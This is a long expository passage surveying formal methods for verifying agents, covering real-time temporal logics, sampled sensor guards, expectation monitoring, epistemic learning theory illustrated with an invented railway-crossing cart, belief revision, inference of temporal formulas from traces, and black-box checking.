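"Extremely expensive" means that the worst-case running time grows faster than a tower of exponentials as high as the formula is long. The original decision procedure for metric interval temporal logic (MITL) had a fault in its translation into timed automata. *Revisiting MITL to Fix Decision Procedures* (2019) repaired the fault without changing the result.

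There are several ways to keep some exact times. For infinite traces, Ouaknine and Worrell proved that model checking is decidable for a safety fragment of MTL that includes G (p → F=1 q). It is decidable because any violation shows in a finite stretch of the trace. They also report Wilke's result that satisfiability is decidable if the number of events per time unit has a fixed limit, a reasonable assumption for many digital controllers. *Partially Punctual Metric Temporal Logic is Decidable* (2014) allows exact times over finite traces in operators about the future or about the past, but not both. In *Generalizing Non-Punctuality for Timed Temporal Logic with Freeze Quantifiers*, Krishna, Madnani and colleagues (2021) weaken the ban on exact times for a logic that can store the time of an event and refer to it later. The resulting logic is more expressive than MITL but no harder to decide.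 Where no algorithm exists, a designer can still attempt a proof by hand. *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2010) mentions a deductive proof system for MTL over continuous time.

Tools came much later than the theory. The first practical one for MITL with future operators appeared in 2017, and the 2026 version of MightyPPL is the first to check requirements such as G (p → F=5 q). It can do so because the negated formula, F (p ∧ ¬F=5 q), requires only one p with no q exactly 5 time units later, so the automaton can guess which p this is and time it with one clock. Ho and colleagues found their tool, MightyPPL, much faster than its closest rival, Tempora, on most of their tests, and Tempora gave wrong answers on several. On one small formula, however, Tempora took 0.004 seconds and one of MightyPPL's two modes took 22 seconds.

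### Guards that were never true

A timed proof usually assumes that the values of the agent's guards reflect the state of the world at every moment. Nilsson specified that a teleo-reactive program evaluates its guards continuously, but a real controller reads its sensors one after another, at intervals. *Approximating Idealised Real-Time Specifications Using Time Bands* (Dongol and Hayes, 2011) shows that such a controller can respond to a state that never existed, because it combines readings taken at different moments.

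The overcautious cart from the invented example, which enters only if the lamp is green and no train is on the crossing, can make this mistake. Suppose the lamp is green while a train passes at step 1, and at step 2 the lamp is red and the train has gone. If the cart reads the lamp at the end of step 1 and the train sensor at the start of step 2, it gets "green" and "no train", although the two were never true together. It enters at step 2 and is on the second half of the crossing at step 4. The green lamp ruled out trains only for steps 2 and 3, so the cart may collide with a train.

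Dongol and Hayes call a state "apparent" if each variable has a value that it really had at some moment during the sampling interval, even if the moments differ. The cart example has two real states and four apparent ones. A guard is *definitely* true if it holds in all apparent states and *possibly* true if it holds in at least one. False combinations of values can arise only if at least two of the guard's variables change during the interval. Otherwise, "definitely" means "throughout the interval" and "possibly" means "at some moment in it".

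Faster sampling shortens the interval between readings but doesn't remove it. In *A timeband framework for modelling real-time systems*, Burns and Hayes (2010) consider a gate with one sensor for "at the top" and another for "at the bottom". It is an error for both to be on at once, but no controller can read them at exactly the same moment, so the requirement includes a tolerance of five seconds. The controller *must* report an error if both sensors stay on for five seconds or more. It *may* report one if each sensor is on at some point within an interval of five seconds or less, even if they are never on at the same time.

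For a guard with one variable, a safety margin solves the problem. Dongol and Hayes use the example of a mine pump that must be stationary whenever the methane level is at or above a critical value. The ideal program stops the pump at that value, but the real one must stop it at a lower level, to allow for how much the methane can rise between two readings and while the pump is stopping. As an invented example, suppose the critical level is 1% and methane rises by at most 0.01 percentage points per second. If up to 2 seconds pass between readings and the pump takes up to 5 seconds to stop, the threshold must be below 0.93%. With this margin, the original safety requirement can be proved again. Dongol and Hayes leave controllers that sample several variables to future work.

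In TeleoR, as Clark and colleagues describe it, sensor readings arrive in batches, and each batch updates the belief store in a single operation, so the program never combines an old batch with a new one. Readings within a batch may still come from different moments, so the designer has to check how the sensors produce them.

*Reasoning about Goal-Directed Real-Time Teleo-Reactive Programs* (Dongol, Hayes and Robinson, 2014) gives the kind of timed proof of progress that was missing for the bottle robot. If the lower rules make a rule's guard true within time L₁, and that rule then reaches the goal within L₂ and keeps its guard true until it does, the program reaches the goal within L₁ + L₂. Applying this repeatedly to a robot that carries cans from a table to a depot gives a bound that is the sum of seven times: turning to see a can, opening the grippers, driving to the can, gripping it,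 turning to see the depot, driving there and letting go. For example, if a full turn takes 4 seconds, moving the grippers takes 2 and crossing the table takes 10, the bound is 34 seconds.

A short program generates the proof obligations for the individual actions, and the designer supplies the environment assumptions that make them true. One such assumption is that a can the robot sees but doesn't yet hold stays where it is. The proof also assumes that the guards are ideal. Dongol and colleagues report from early experiments that proving progress with sampled guards is hard, because what the robot observes can differ from the actual state.

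### Expectations that a trace can violate

So far, a rule written as a formula excludes every trace that breaks it. This is often unsuitable for a rule such as "return the book in three days", because people do return books late and the library needs a further rule for when they do. *Modelling and Monitoring Interdependent Expectations* (Cranefield, Winikoff and Vasconcelos, 2011) uses conditional rules that keep such traces and label them. A rule λ ⇒ ρ means that whenever λ becomes true, ρ is expected. Three operators give the status of the expectation at a given step: Exp (active), Fulf (fulfilled) and Viol (violated). An expectation, such as "the sun will rise each morning", need not be anyone's duty.

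A checking program rewrites an active expectation at every step, replacing what it can already evaluate and carrying the rest forward. With one state per day and a loan of three days, the rule *borrowed* ⇒ F≤3 *returned* develops as follows if the reader keeps the book:

| Day | Current expectation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (borrowed) | F≤3 returned | active |
| 1 | F≤2 returned | active |
| 2 | F≤1 returned | active |
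| 3 | returned | active and violated |

Viol is true only on day 3, because the program does not carry a settled expectation forward. Without the deadline, Viol would never become true.

Cranefield and colleagues allow these operators inside other rules. The rule Viol(borrowed, F≤3 returned) ⇒ fine adds the expectation of a fine when the book is late. An event can also end a period of validity, as when an employee has limited access to resources until passing a test. This nesting causes no circularity in time, because the truth of Exp, Fulf and Viol at a step never depends on later steps. The method only detects what has happened, but Cranefield and colleagues suggest an agent could use it to compare possible next actions by checking the history extended by each one. They leave this to future work.

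Separate expectations for the lamp and the cart at the crossing help to locate a fault. Suppose a cart reaches the crossing at step 0 and the lamp stays red for the next hundred steps. The lamp first violates its rule, s ≤ 50 ⇒ F≤9 green, at step 9. The cart does not violate its rule, waiting ⇒ F≤61 across, until step 61, and by then the record already shows that the environment assumption behind the cart's bound has failed.

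## What an agent can come to know about the rules in force

So far, the cart at the invented crossing has always known what a green lamp means. Suppose now that the lamp follows one of two regimes, and the cart sees the lamp and the trains but isn't told which regime is in force. In regime A, a green lamp at step t rules out trains at steps t+1 and t+2, as before. In regime B, a red lamp rules them out instead, and trains may follow a green one. A proof about this cart has to establish what it can learn about the regime from its observations, and what it may do until it has learned it.

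### Knowledge and belief as operators

An LTL formula describes one trace. What an agent knows also depends on other traces, because a cart that has seen a green lamp and no trains could be on a trace of either regime. Two more operators take this into account:

- K φ ("the agent knows φ") holds at step t if φ holds at step t of every possible trace on which the agent has made the same observations so far.
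- bel φ ("the agent believes φ") holds at step t if φ holds at step t of the most plausible of those traces.

The possible traces are those that satisfy the environment assumptions. To define belief, the designer must also rank these traces by plausibility. Here the meaning of *bel* comes from the set of traces, whereas in the proofs about robots it referred to what a program had stored as a belief. The literature usually writes belief as B, which would be confusing next to a regime B.

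The formula K φ → φ is always true because the actual trace is one of those that fit the observations, but bel φ → φ can be false because the actual trace may not be among the most plausible ones.

Knowledge in this sense requires no reasoning by the agent. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, applies it to ten-line programs and shows how much it depends on the rest of the system. In one of his examples, four agents in a network each start with a number, and the first agent must print the largest number and nothing else. Its own number is 75, and its neighbour sends it the number 100. The first agent now knows the answer if each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, but not if the neighbour only reports its own number. An agent can also learn from not receiving a message. Suppose that every message takes one step, that no agent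 is more than three links away, and that agents pass on a number only if it is larger than any they have sent before. If the first agent hears of 100 at step 1 and of nothing larger by step 3, it knows that 100 is the maximum.

### Certainty and convergence

Formal learning theory studies what a learner can work out from a growing body of data. It starts from a list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis allows certain observations. The learner receives all the observations that the true hypothesis allows, and no others, one at a time and in any order. In *finite identification*, the learner may answer only once, so it has to wait until it is certain. In *identification in the limit*, which E. M. Gold introduced in 1967, the learner may change its guess any finite number of times, as long as it eventually settles on the true hypothesis.

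Dégremont and Gierasimczuk, in *Can doxastic agents learn?*, expressed both notions in temporal logic. With i for "hypothesis i is true" and ∀ for "on every continuation", the formulas are

- finite identification: i → ∀ F K i
- identification in the limit: i → ∀ F G bel i

The second formula must hold under at least one ranking of the hypotheses by plausibility. Both formulas need the quantifier ∀ because, if success on *some* continuation were enough, a particular order of observations could encode the answer. Gierasimczuk (2010) proved in *Knowing One's Limits* that the formulas match the original definitions. Her version of the first formula has F G K i, where the G makes no difference because true observations cannot undo knowledge of a fact that never changes.

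Two theorems state which lists of hypotheses are learnable. Mukouchi's theorem covers finite identification, which is possible if every hypothesis allows some finite set of observations that no other hypothesis allows in full. Once the learner has seen every observation in one of these sets, only the hypothesis that allows them all is left.

Angluin's condition for identification in the limit is weaker. Each hypothesis i must allow a finite set of observations such that any other hypothesis allowing the whole set also allows some observation that i forbids. The learner can then safely guess i after seeing the set, because if another hypothesis is true, an observation that i forbids will eventually appear and the learner can correct itself. Both conditions are necessary and sufficient. If the learner is a program, there must also be a program that produces these sets.

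The difficulty of learning depends on whether the data can rule out the alternatives, not on how many hypotheses there are. *Inductive Inference and Epistemic Modal Logic* (Gierasimczuk, 2023) gives an infinite list of hypotheses that is finitely identifiable. Under each hypothesis, the data are the multiples of a different prime number, so the first prime to appear identifies the correct hypothesis. A list of two hypotheses, "only 0 appears" and "0 and 1 appear", is not finitely identifiable, because a learner who has seen only 0s can never rule out a later 1.

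A designer who can choose an agent's tests would like a small set of observations that is enough to identify the rules in force. Gierasimczuk showed in 2010 that, for a finite list of finite hypotheses, it is easy to find a sufficient set with no redundant observations, but finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

### Counting faults

The two kinds of learning differ for a machine that can have any finite number of faults, including zero, during its infinite run. An agent watches the machine and always guesses that the total is the number of faults seen so far. If faults occur only at steps 2, 5 and 11, the guess is 3 from step 11 on, so F G bel (exactly 3 faults) is true. But K (exactly 3 faults) is false at every step, because the agent can never rule out a fourth fault.

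Every set of observations that fits "exactly 3 faults" also fits "exactly 4 faults", so Mukouchi's condition fails. Angluin's condition holds because, once three faults have occurred, every other hypothesis that still fits predicts more faults.

In this situation the agent can know that its guess will eventually become right and stay right, since this is true on every possible trace, but it never knows that this has already happened. Dégremont and Gierasimczuk call the state it ends up in "non-introspective knowledge".

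Adding one more hypothesis, "there will be infinitely many faults", makes the list unlearnable. Suppose that some learner could handle the longer list. Then one can construct a trace on which it fails:

1. Let faults occur until the learner guesses "infinitely many". It must do so at some point, or it would fail on the trace where the faults go on forever.
2. Stop the faults until the learner guesses the exact number so far. It must do this too, or it would fail on the trace where they never resume.
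3. Go back to the first step.

The resulting trace has infinitely many faults, but the learner changes its hypothesis infinitely often. In terms of Angluin's condition, every finite set of faults also fits some hypothesis "exactly n", which allows fewer faults than "infinitely many" does.

This affects the environment assumptions used in liveness proofs. The cart's arrival proof assumes G F green, meaning that the lamp is green infinitely often. The same argument, with green lamps in place of faults, shows that an agent that only watches the lamp cannot learn whether this assumption is true, even in the limit.

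A time limit changes what the agent can learn, as it did in the network example. Suppose that any first fault comes by step 50 and each later fault comes within 50 steps of the one before. The agent can guess "infinitely many" until 50 steps pass without a fault, then switch to the number it has counted. It eventually knows the number of faults if that number is finite. If there are infinitely many, its guess is right from the start, though it never knows this.

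Often an agent doesn't need to identify the true hypothesis. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems*, by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, studies questions that divide the hypotheses into groups, where the learner only has to settle on the right group. Even if infinitely many faults are possible, an agent can learn whether there will be at least three by answering "no" until the third one occurs and "yes" from then on. An agent that takes ever finer measurements of a real number can't in general settle on its exact value, but it can settle on whether the value is below a given limit.

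In all these results, the learner is given the list of hypotheses, unlike algorithms that construct candidate formulas from data. It must also succeed on every trace, whereas statistical learning tolerates a small probability of failure.

### Acting before and after the agent knows

Suppose an agent may take some action only if φ is true, which is the requirement G (act → φ). For the cart, the action is entering and φ is "no train comes at the next two steps". If the action's guard is K φ, the requirement holds at every step of every trace, because K φ implies φ.

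Moses argues that if φ is a necessary condition for an action, then *knowing* φ is a necessary condition too. He calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. Suppose an agent acts without knowing φ. Then on another possible trace it has the same information but φ is false. Because the agent chooses its actions from its information alone, it can take the same action there and violate the requirement. One of his examples is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. When it loses contact with the bank, it has to turn away even a customer with a large balance, although its specification mentions the balance but not the machine's knowledge.

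A real program may not draw a conclusion as soon as its data imply it. Gierasimczuk (2023) reports that a program can finitely identify some lists of hypotheses that no program can always identify at the earliest point the data allow. The delay makes the agent start acting later but does not make it less safe, since a guard that becomes true later than K φ still implies φ.

An agent that acts on belief gives a weaker guarantee than one that acts on knowledge, because it can act when φ is false until its beliefs settle. One can prove only F G (act → φ), which means that violations eventually stop. This is a liveness property, so it allows any finite number of collisions before then.

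The number of violations also cannot be bounded in advance. Suppose an operator may start the faulty machine only if it will have no more faults. The agent counting the faults starts it whenever it believes there will be no more. After each fault, the agent believes that this was the last one and starts the machine again. If there are n faults in total, its belief is wrong n times, and n can be any number. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) describes such learning as a prediction game in which the bound on errors may depend on which hypothesis is true, whereas in classic online learning one bound must cover all hypotheses.

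### A crossing with two regimes

The cart cannot enter the crossing safely until it knows the regime, because whatever the lamp's colour, some possible trace leads to a collision. If the lamp is green at step t, the regime may be B, and a train may come at step t+2. If the lamp is red, the regime may be A, and a train may also come at step t+2.

If the regime never changes, the first train identifies it. In regime A, a train can come only if the lamp was red at the two previous steps, and in regime B only if it was green at both. So if the lamp was red just before the first train came, the regime is A and the cart can enter on green from then on. If the lamp was green, the regime is B and the cart can enter on red.

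Both regimes, however, allow that no train ever comes. In that case, a cautious cart that acts only on what it knows waits forever at the empty crossing. To guarantee that the cart arrives, we need the environment assumption `F train`, which says that a train eventually comes. Learning theory makes a similar assumption, that the learner is guaranteed to receive every observation the true hypothesis allows.

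A trusting cart acts on belief instead. It starts out believing that the regime is A and changes its mind if a train proves otherwise. If both colours appear infinitely often, the two carts compare as follows:

| | Collisions | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious cart | none | only if a train comes |
| Trusting cart | at most one | always, if it survives the collision |

The bound here is one because the list contains only two hypotheses and a collision refutes the wrong one. The cart enters on green and a train hits it within two steps, which shows that the regime is B. The trusting cart still does not satisfy the requirement *no collision*.

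### When the regime changes silently

The results on learning assume that the true hypothesis stays the same. Gierasimczuk (2010) calls the corresponding condition on traces "propositional stability", meaning that the basic facts do not change as events take place. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* likewise assumes a fixed true hypothesis. A regime that can switch without any signal breaks this assumption. The cart may still learn that regime B was in force at step 5, and it will know this forever, but it may not know which regime is in force now.

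If the regime could switch at any step, no observation would ever give the cart this knowledge, because each train only provides information about the steps before it. Suppose, therefore, that every regime lasts at least 20 steps. The run may start partway through a regime, and a promise that the lamp has made stays valid for its two steps even if the regime changes in the meantime. Here is part of a run:

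| Step | Lamp | Train | What the cart can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | green | no | |
| 5 | green | no | |
| 6 | red | yes | the regime was B at step 5 |
| 7 | red | no | |
| 8 | red | no | |
| 9 | red | no | |
| 10 | green | yes | the regime was A at step 9 |

At step 6 the cart knows that the regime was B a moment ago. It still can't enter on red, because regime B may have begun long before and may have just ended.

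At step 10 it knows that the regime was B at step 5 and A at step 9, so A began at step 6 at the earliest. A lasts at least 20 steps, so it must stay in force through step 25. The cart may therefore enter on green at any step from 10 to 25. If it enters at step 25, it is on the rails at steps 26 and 27, and the promise made at step 25 covers both. If a change of regime cancelled open promises, the last safe step would be 23.

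Further trains that confirm regime A do not extend this period. Suppose the lamp is red at steps 22 and 23 and a train comes at step 24. This shows that A was in force at step 23, which the cart already knew. It does not show that A began later than step 6, so A may still end after step 25. After that the cart has to wait until it observes another change.

If consecutive trains at steps u and v show different regimes, the new regime began at step u at the earliest. The cart may enter on the new regime's safe colour from step v through step u+19, which is 20 − (v − u) steps. In the example, u is 6 and v is 10, which gives 16 steps. If the trains are 20 or more steps apart, the cart has no such steps. A confirming train can still help with the next change, because it moves u forward and makes the next entry period longer.

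The no-collision proof for this cart relies only on the minimum of 20 steps and the lamp's guarantees, not on how often trains come. Proving that the cart arrives also requires that the regime change at least once after the cart reaches the crossing, that trains come soon before and soon after the change, and that the lamp show the safe colour while the cart may enter. If the lamp settles into regime A forever, the cautious cart may wait forever, because it can never rule out that A has just ended.

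The trusting cart, which assumes that the last regime it observed is still in force, would get across in that case. But it can collide after every change of regime. If the regime keeps changing, the cart's beliefs never settle, and not even F G (act → φ) is provable. The simplest repair is to make the changes visible, for example with a second lamp that shows the regime, though the designer then has to establish that this lamp is right.

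### Observations that may be wrong

A cart that mistakes a shadow for a train may conclude that the wrong regime is in force. Whether it can recover depends on how it revises its beliefs. Baltag and Smets (2011), in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, describe three common methods, which correspond to different levels of trust in the source of the information:

- *Conditioning* deletes every hypothesis that contradicts the new observation. It suits a source that is never wrong.
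- *Lexicographic revision* keeps all hypotheses but ranks every one that fits the observation above every one that doesn't. Within the two groups, the order stays the same. It suits a source that is highly reliable but can make mistakes.
- *Minimal revision* moves only the most plausible of the fitting hypotheses to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking alone. It suits a source that the agent barely trusts.

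The agent always believes the hypothesis at the top of its ranking. To compare the methods, suppose the invented crossing has a north and a south track. The three hypotheses are that trains are allowed to use only the north track, only the south track, or both, and the last is true. The agent starts with the ranking *north, south, both*, then sees a train on the north track, one on the south, and another on the north.

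| Method | After a north train | After a south train | After another north train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | north, both | both | both |
| Lexicographic | north, both, south | both, south, north | both, north, south |
| Minimal | north, south, both | south, north, both | north, south, both |

Minimal revision loses the earlier observation each time. If the trains keep alternating, so does the agent's belief, even though everything it has seen is true. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019) uses an example with this structure to prove that minimal revision cannot learn everything that is learnable. No initial ranking helps, because any ranking that lets the agent learn *north* and *south* puts each of them above *both*.

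Conditioning and lexicographic revision can learn everything that is learnable in the limit if the data are true and complete and the initial ranking is suitable. A suitable ranking may have no most plausible hypothesis. For example, hypothesis n could be that the waiting times at a crossing are n steps or longer, and that every such time eventually occurs. The best guess is always the shortest time seen so far, so the ranking has to make a larger n more plausible than a smaller one, and no hypothesis is most plausible before the first observation. If an agent instead starts with some n as the most plausible, and the true value is larger, no observation will contradict its belief. Baltag and colleagues proved that the same happens with any method that keeps its current belief whenever the new observation fits it.

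Minimal revision can still learn every finitely identifiable list of hypotheses, as Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) proved in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*. The agent succeeds if it starts by ranking all hypotheses as equally plausible, though some unequal rankings also work. With the equal ranking, the most plausible hypotheses are always those that fit everything seen so far, and their number shrinks until one is left.

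A 2025 proof shows that minimal revision can learn any finite list if the agent can also observe negative facts, such as "no trains use the south track". Baltag and colleagues claimed in 2019 that it fails with negative facts too, but their four-hypothesis counterexample leaves out the negative observations. The 2025 proof therefore seems more reliable for finite lists.

The order changes when some observations are false. Baltag and colleagues consider data with finitely many errors, each corrected by a later observation. Conditioning can fail after a single error, because it may delete the true hypothesis and cannot restore it. Minimal revision cannot learn everything under these conditions either. Baccini and colleagues found that not all of their positive results hold when the data contain errors.

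Lexicographic revision does recover from an error that is later corrected. It effectively sorts the hypotheses by whether they fit the latest observation, then breaks ties by the one before, and so on back to the initial ranking. If the agent first hears that trains use the south track and later hears that they don't, the later report already separates the hypotheses on this point, so the earlier one has no ties left to break. The final ranking is the same as it would have been without the error. Baltag and colleagues proved that the method therefore still learns everything learnable, as long as the agent can observe negative facts.

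This recovery concerns belief only. If any report may be false and a correction can take arbitrarily long, the cart never knows which regime is in force, so it never enters if it acts only on what it knows. A deadline for corrections restores some knowledge. Suppose the cart's train sensor may report a train that isn't there but always corrects the mistake within 5 steps. In the run above, if the reports from steps 6 and 10 are not corrected within that time, the cart can rely on the first from step 11 and the second from step 15. It may then enter on green from step 15 to step 25, which leaves it 11 steps instead of 16.

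## Inferring rules and models from observed behaviour

In the example of the cart that had to tell regime A from regime B, these were the only two candidates, and they were specified in advance. Often no such list is available, and a program has to construct the candidates from recorded traces. The result may be a temporal formula, which can serve as an environment assumption, or an automaton that imitates an agent whose own program is hidden.

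### The smallest formula that fits

The usual input is a set of accepted traces and a set of rejected ones. The task, in the wording of *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025), is to find a formula of minimal size that separates the two sets: true of every accepted trace and false of every rejected one. (LTLf is LTL over finite traces, which much of this work uses because recordings end.)

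In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) used a SAT solver for this search, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a set of constraints. For a given size n, the variables describe an unknown formula with n subformulas. They encode each subformula's operator (for example, "number 3 is a G"), the smaller subformulas that operator applies to, and whether the subformula is true at each step of each trace. The constraints make these values agree with the meaning of the operators, and require the whole formula to be true at step 0 of the accepted traces and false at step 0 of the rejected ones. If no values satisfy the constraints, the method tries n + 1.

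Suppose that an engineer at the invented crossing knows what the lamp's colours mean, and has labelled two traces:

| Trace | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 onwards | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | green | red | red | accepted |
| 2 | red | green | red, train | red | rejected |

The formula G (green → X ¬train) fits both traces, but so does G ¬train, "no train ever comes". The first has six subformulas and the second has three, so the program returns the second rather than the first. It could equally return F train → train, which also has three subformulas and means "if a train ever comes, one is there at step 0", a rule that a person would be unlikely to propose. Neider and Gavran point out that several minimal formulas with different meanings may fit the same data, and that their program can produce more of them on request.

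A trace that separates G ¬train from G (green → X ¬train) has a train but no green lamp before it, such as

red; red, train; red, red, …

If the engineer accepts this trace, that rules out both three-part formulas. The lamp's rule is still not the smallest that fits, because X X ¬train, "no train at step 2", has only four subformulas and agrees with all three labels. Formulas of this kind always exist, because a row of X operators can describe the first step at which any accepted trace differs from any rejected one, and these descriptions can then be combined. This guarantees that the search ends, but such a formula only restates the data.

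In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) studied every combination of F, G, X, ∧ and ∨. Finding the smallest formula that fits the examples is NP-complete if the combination includes X with ∧ or ∨, F with ∧, or G with ∨, even when each step shows one of only two or three symbols. For a fixed set of symbols, all other combinations are solvable in polynomial time, but they can express little. An exhaustive search would go through up to (4s + 20)^k formulas of size k, where s is the number of symbols. The crossing has four symbols (two lamp colours, with or without a train), so the limit for size 6 is about 2.2 billion formulas.

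Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, traced the difficulty of learning formulas to operators that join two formulas, such as ∧ and U. Learning is NP-complete when a formula may contain any number of these operators, whichever of them the language allows, but learning LTL formulas becomes easy when the number is fixed in advance.

### Accepted traces only, and wrong labels

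A working lamp never produces a rejected trace. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) gives more serious cases, such as medical devices and self-driving cars, where collecting rejected traces would mean injuring people. But without rejected traces, the smallest formula that fits is *true*, which holds on every trace and so gives no information about the system.

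One remedy is to prefer formulas that allow as few traces as possible. On its own, this preference leads to a formula that allows exactly the recorded traces, so Roy and colleagues also limit the formula's size. Their program returns a formula within that limit that fits the traces, and no other fitting formula within the limit allows strictly fewer traces. This makes the problem well defined but doesn't ensure that the answer is right. Gold proved in 1967 that accepted examples alone cannot identify every such formula, even in the limit. The reason is the same as for the agent that could not learn whether a machine would have infinitely many faults.

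The preference for strict formulas is also risky if the result is used as an environment assumption, because it favours assumptions that are too strong.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid trivial answers in another way, by looking for formulas that the observed agent satisfies much better than an agent acting at random would. The formula *true* scores badly because random behaviour satisfies it equally well. The method needs a model of the environment to work out how a random agent would behave.

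A single mislabelled trace can rule out the correct formula, or force the learner to return a long one that treats the mistake as an exception. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021) therefore look for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a chosen share of the traces, such as 5%. In their version of the SAT method, the solver must satisfy the constraints on the formula's structure and meaning, but it may violate the constraint for each label for a penalty.

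Kasenberg and Scheutz instead count violations within a trace. Their "violation cost" is the smallest number of steps to delete so that the trace satisfies the formula, with later steps counting less. A trace with a train at one step and a trace with a train at every step both violate G ¬train, but the first has a much lower violation cost.

Either method may discard the evidence that matters most for safety. If one trace in two hundred shows a train right after a green lamp, a 5% limit lets the program treat that trace as noise. Someone should look at each trace that the formula gets wrong before using the formula to prove a safety property.

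In *Inductive Learning of Temporal Advice Formulae for Guiding Planners*, Skaisgiris (2025) learned formulas from only a few examples, and the formulas carried over to new cases as long as the examples clearly distinguished good behaviour from bad.

### Choosing which trace to ask about

The methods so far are passive, meaning they take the traces as given. The third trace at the crossing was useful because it was chosen to separate two candidates. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, turn this way of choosing traces into a procedure. It uses a teacher who knows which behaviour is acceptable but need not know any logic.

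1. The program lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the labels so far, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis.
2. It picks a rival from the list and searches for a trace on which the two disagree.
3. If there is no such trace, the two formulas mean the same, and the program drops the rival. Otherwise the teacher labels the trace, which refutes either the hypothesis or the rival, along with every other formula that disagrees with the label.
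4. The program stops when it cannot tell any remaining rival from the hypothesis.

If the correct formula is on the list at the start, no label can remove it, so the program ends with a formula equivalent to it. In one example, the user of a delivery robot wanted every pickup to be followed by a delivery before the next pickup. The program found G (pickup → X (¬pickup U deliver)) after the user labelled 20 traces, or 16 when the user also hinted in ordinary language that a delivery should follow a pickup.

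Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher, running each target five times. For 20 targets the program could ask about any trace. The other 16 belonged to four standard test environments, such as one where a taxi picks up a passenger, and for these the program could ask only about traces that can occur in the environment.

| | Any trace | Traces possible in the environment |
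|---|---|---|
| Correct when comparing all rivals | 100 of 100 runs | 80 of 80 runs |
| Labelled traces per run, on average | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Correct when comparing only the top three rivals | 64 to 100 of 100 | 40 to 64 of 80 |

The ranges in the last row depend on how the program ranks the rivals. The shortcut fails when the top three are all rewritings of the hypothesis, because the program then stops before it reaches the real rivals further down. Random tests often missed these failures. In the environments, 60 random traces exposed 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 traces exposed 21. The formulas that the tests missed disagreed with the target on at most about 0.2% of random runs, which may be accurate enough for a prediction but not for a proof about all traces.

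Even a correct inference may hold only in the environment where the behaviour was observed. For the taxi, "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up, and later deliver" are equivalent because no delivery is possible without a pickup. If the environment changes, the two may no longer be equivalent.

The main advantage over passive methods is that the program can detect when formulas with different meanings fit its data, and can request a trace that distinguishes them. It also constructed candidates faster than a version that uses a SAT solver, as Neider and Gavran do. With targets of size 7, a run took 8.8 seconds, compared with 22.4 for the SAT version. It uses more memory, however, because it stores the formulas it generates. When the size limit was two above the target's size, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and needed 3.4 GB. The SAT version needed 0.6 GB but finished only two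 of eight runs within ten minutes, because it spent its time excluding different encodings of the same formulas.

Some earlier active methods require the teacher to judge whether a proposed formula is right and to construct a counterexample if it isn't. Roy and Huang's teacher only labels traces, but must never make a mistake. The experiments also assumed that the target formula's size was known to within one. When the program used a wrong hint to restrict its list of candidate formulas, it found the right formula in only 54% to 74% of runs, but a wrong hint that only changed the order of the candidates did no lasting harm.

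### Learning an automaton of a sealed agent

Suppose now that the verifier can reset the cart's controller, feed it lamp and train readings, and record what it does, but cannot see its rules. If the controller has finitely many internal states, an algorithm by Dana Angluin can reconstruct it as an automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query returns the controller's response to a given sequence of inputs. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns an input sequence on which the automaton goes wrong.

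The algorithm tells hidden states apart by what happens next. After one red lamp the cart is still waiting, and after one green lamp it is on the crossing. If the next lamp is red, the waiting cart keeps waiting but the cart on the crossing continues, so the automaton needs a separate state for each. The algorithm adds states after each wrong proposal until the automaton is correct.

A sealed box can answer membership queries, but not equivalence queries. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, replaced these with model checking and tests:

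1. Learn an automaton from the experiments so far, and model-check it against the requirement.
2. If the checker finds a violation, try it on the real agent. If the agent does the same, this is a genuine fault. If not, the automaton is wrong, and the failed attempt helps to correct it.
3. If the checker finds no violation, test whether the automaton and the agent respond alike. Any difference goes back to step 1.

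In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to check every intermediate automaton, as black-box checking does, rather than only the final one. They used 77 models of real systems, including Bluetooth devices, secure-connection software and industrial controllers, with 310 known violations of safety properties. Where the full model could be learned, black-box checking found a violation with an average of 3% of the queries needed to learn it. It found 304 of the 310 violations in at least one of 50 repetitions, and an average of 278 per repetition. The savings were much smaller when no fault was left to find, as finishing then took 92% as many queries as learning the model.

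The automaton can be wrong even if the third step reveals no difference. Suppose a controller behaves exactly like the cart's, except that it enters on red after one particular pattern of trains during the first twenty steps of red light. There are 2²⁰ such patterns, about a million, and testing all of them would not rule out a controller that waits for a pattern of twenty-one steps. Peled and colleagues use automata of this type, called combination locks, to prove that no method can avoid the problem. If an agent may have n states and accepts p different inputs, the worst case takes on the order of p^(n−1) experiments.

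A guarantee therefore needs an upper bound on the number of hidden states. Given the bound n and a learned automaton with l states, a known set of tests can rule out every other automaton with at most n states. The number of tests grows with p^(n−l+1), so each additional state the agent might have multiplies it by p. The crossing has four possible readings, so p is 4, and allowing for ten more states multiplies the number of tests by about a million.

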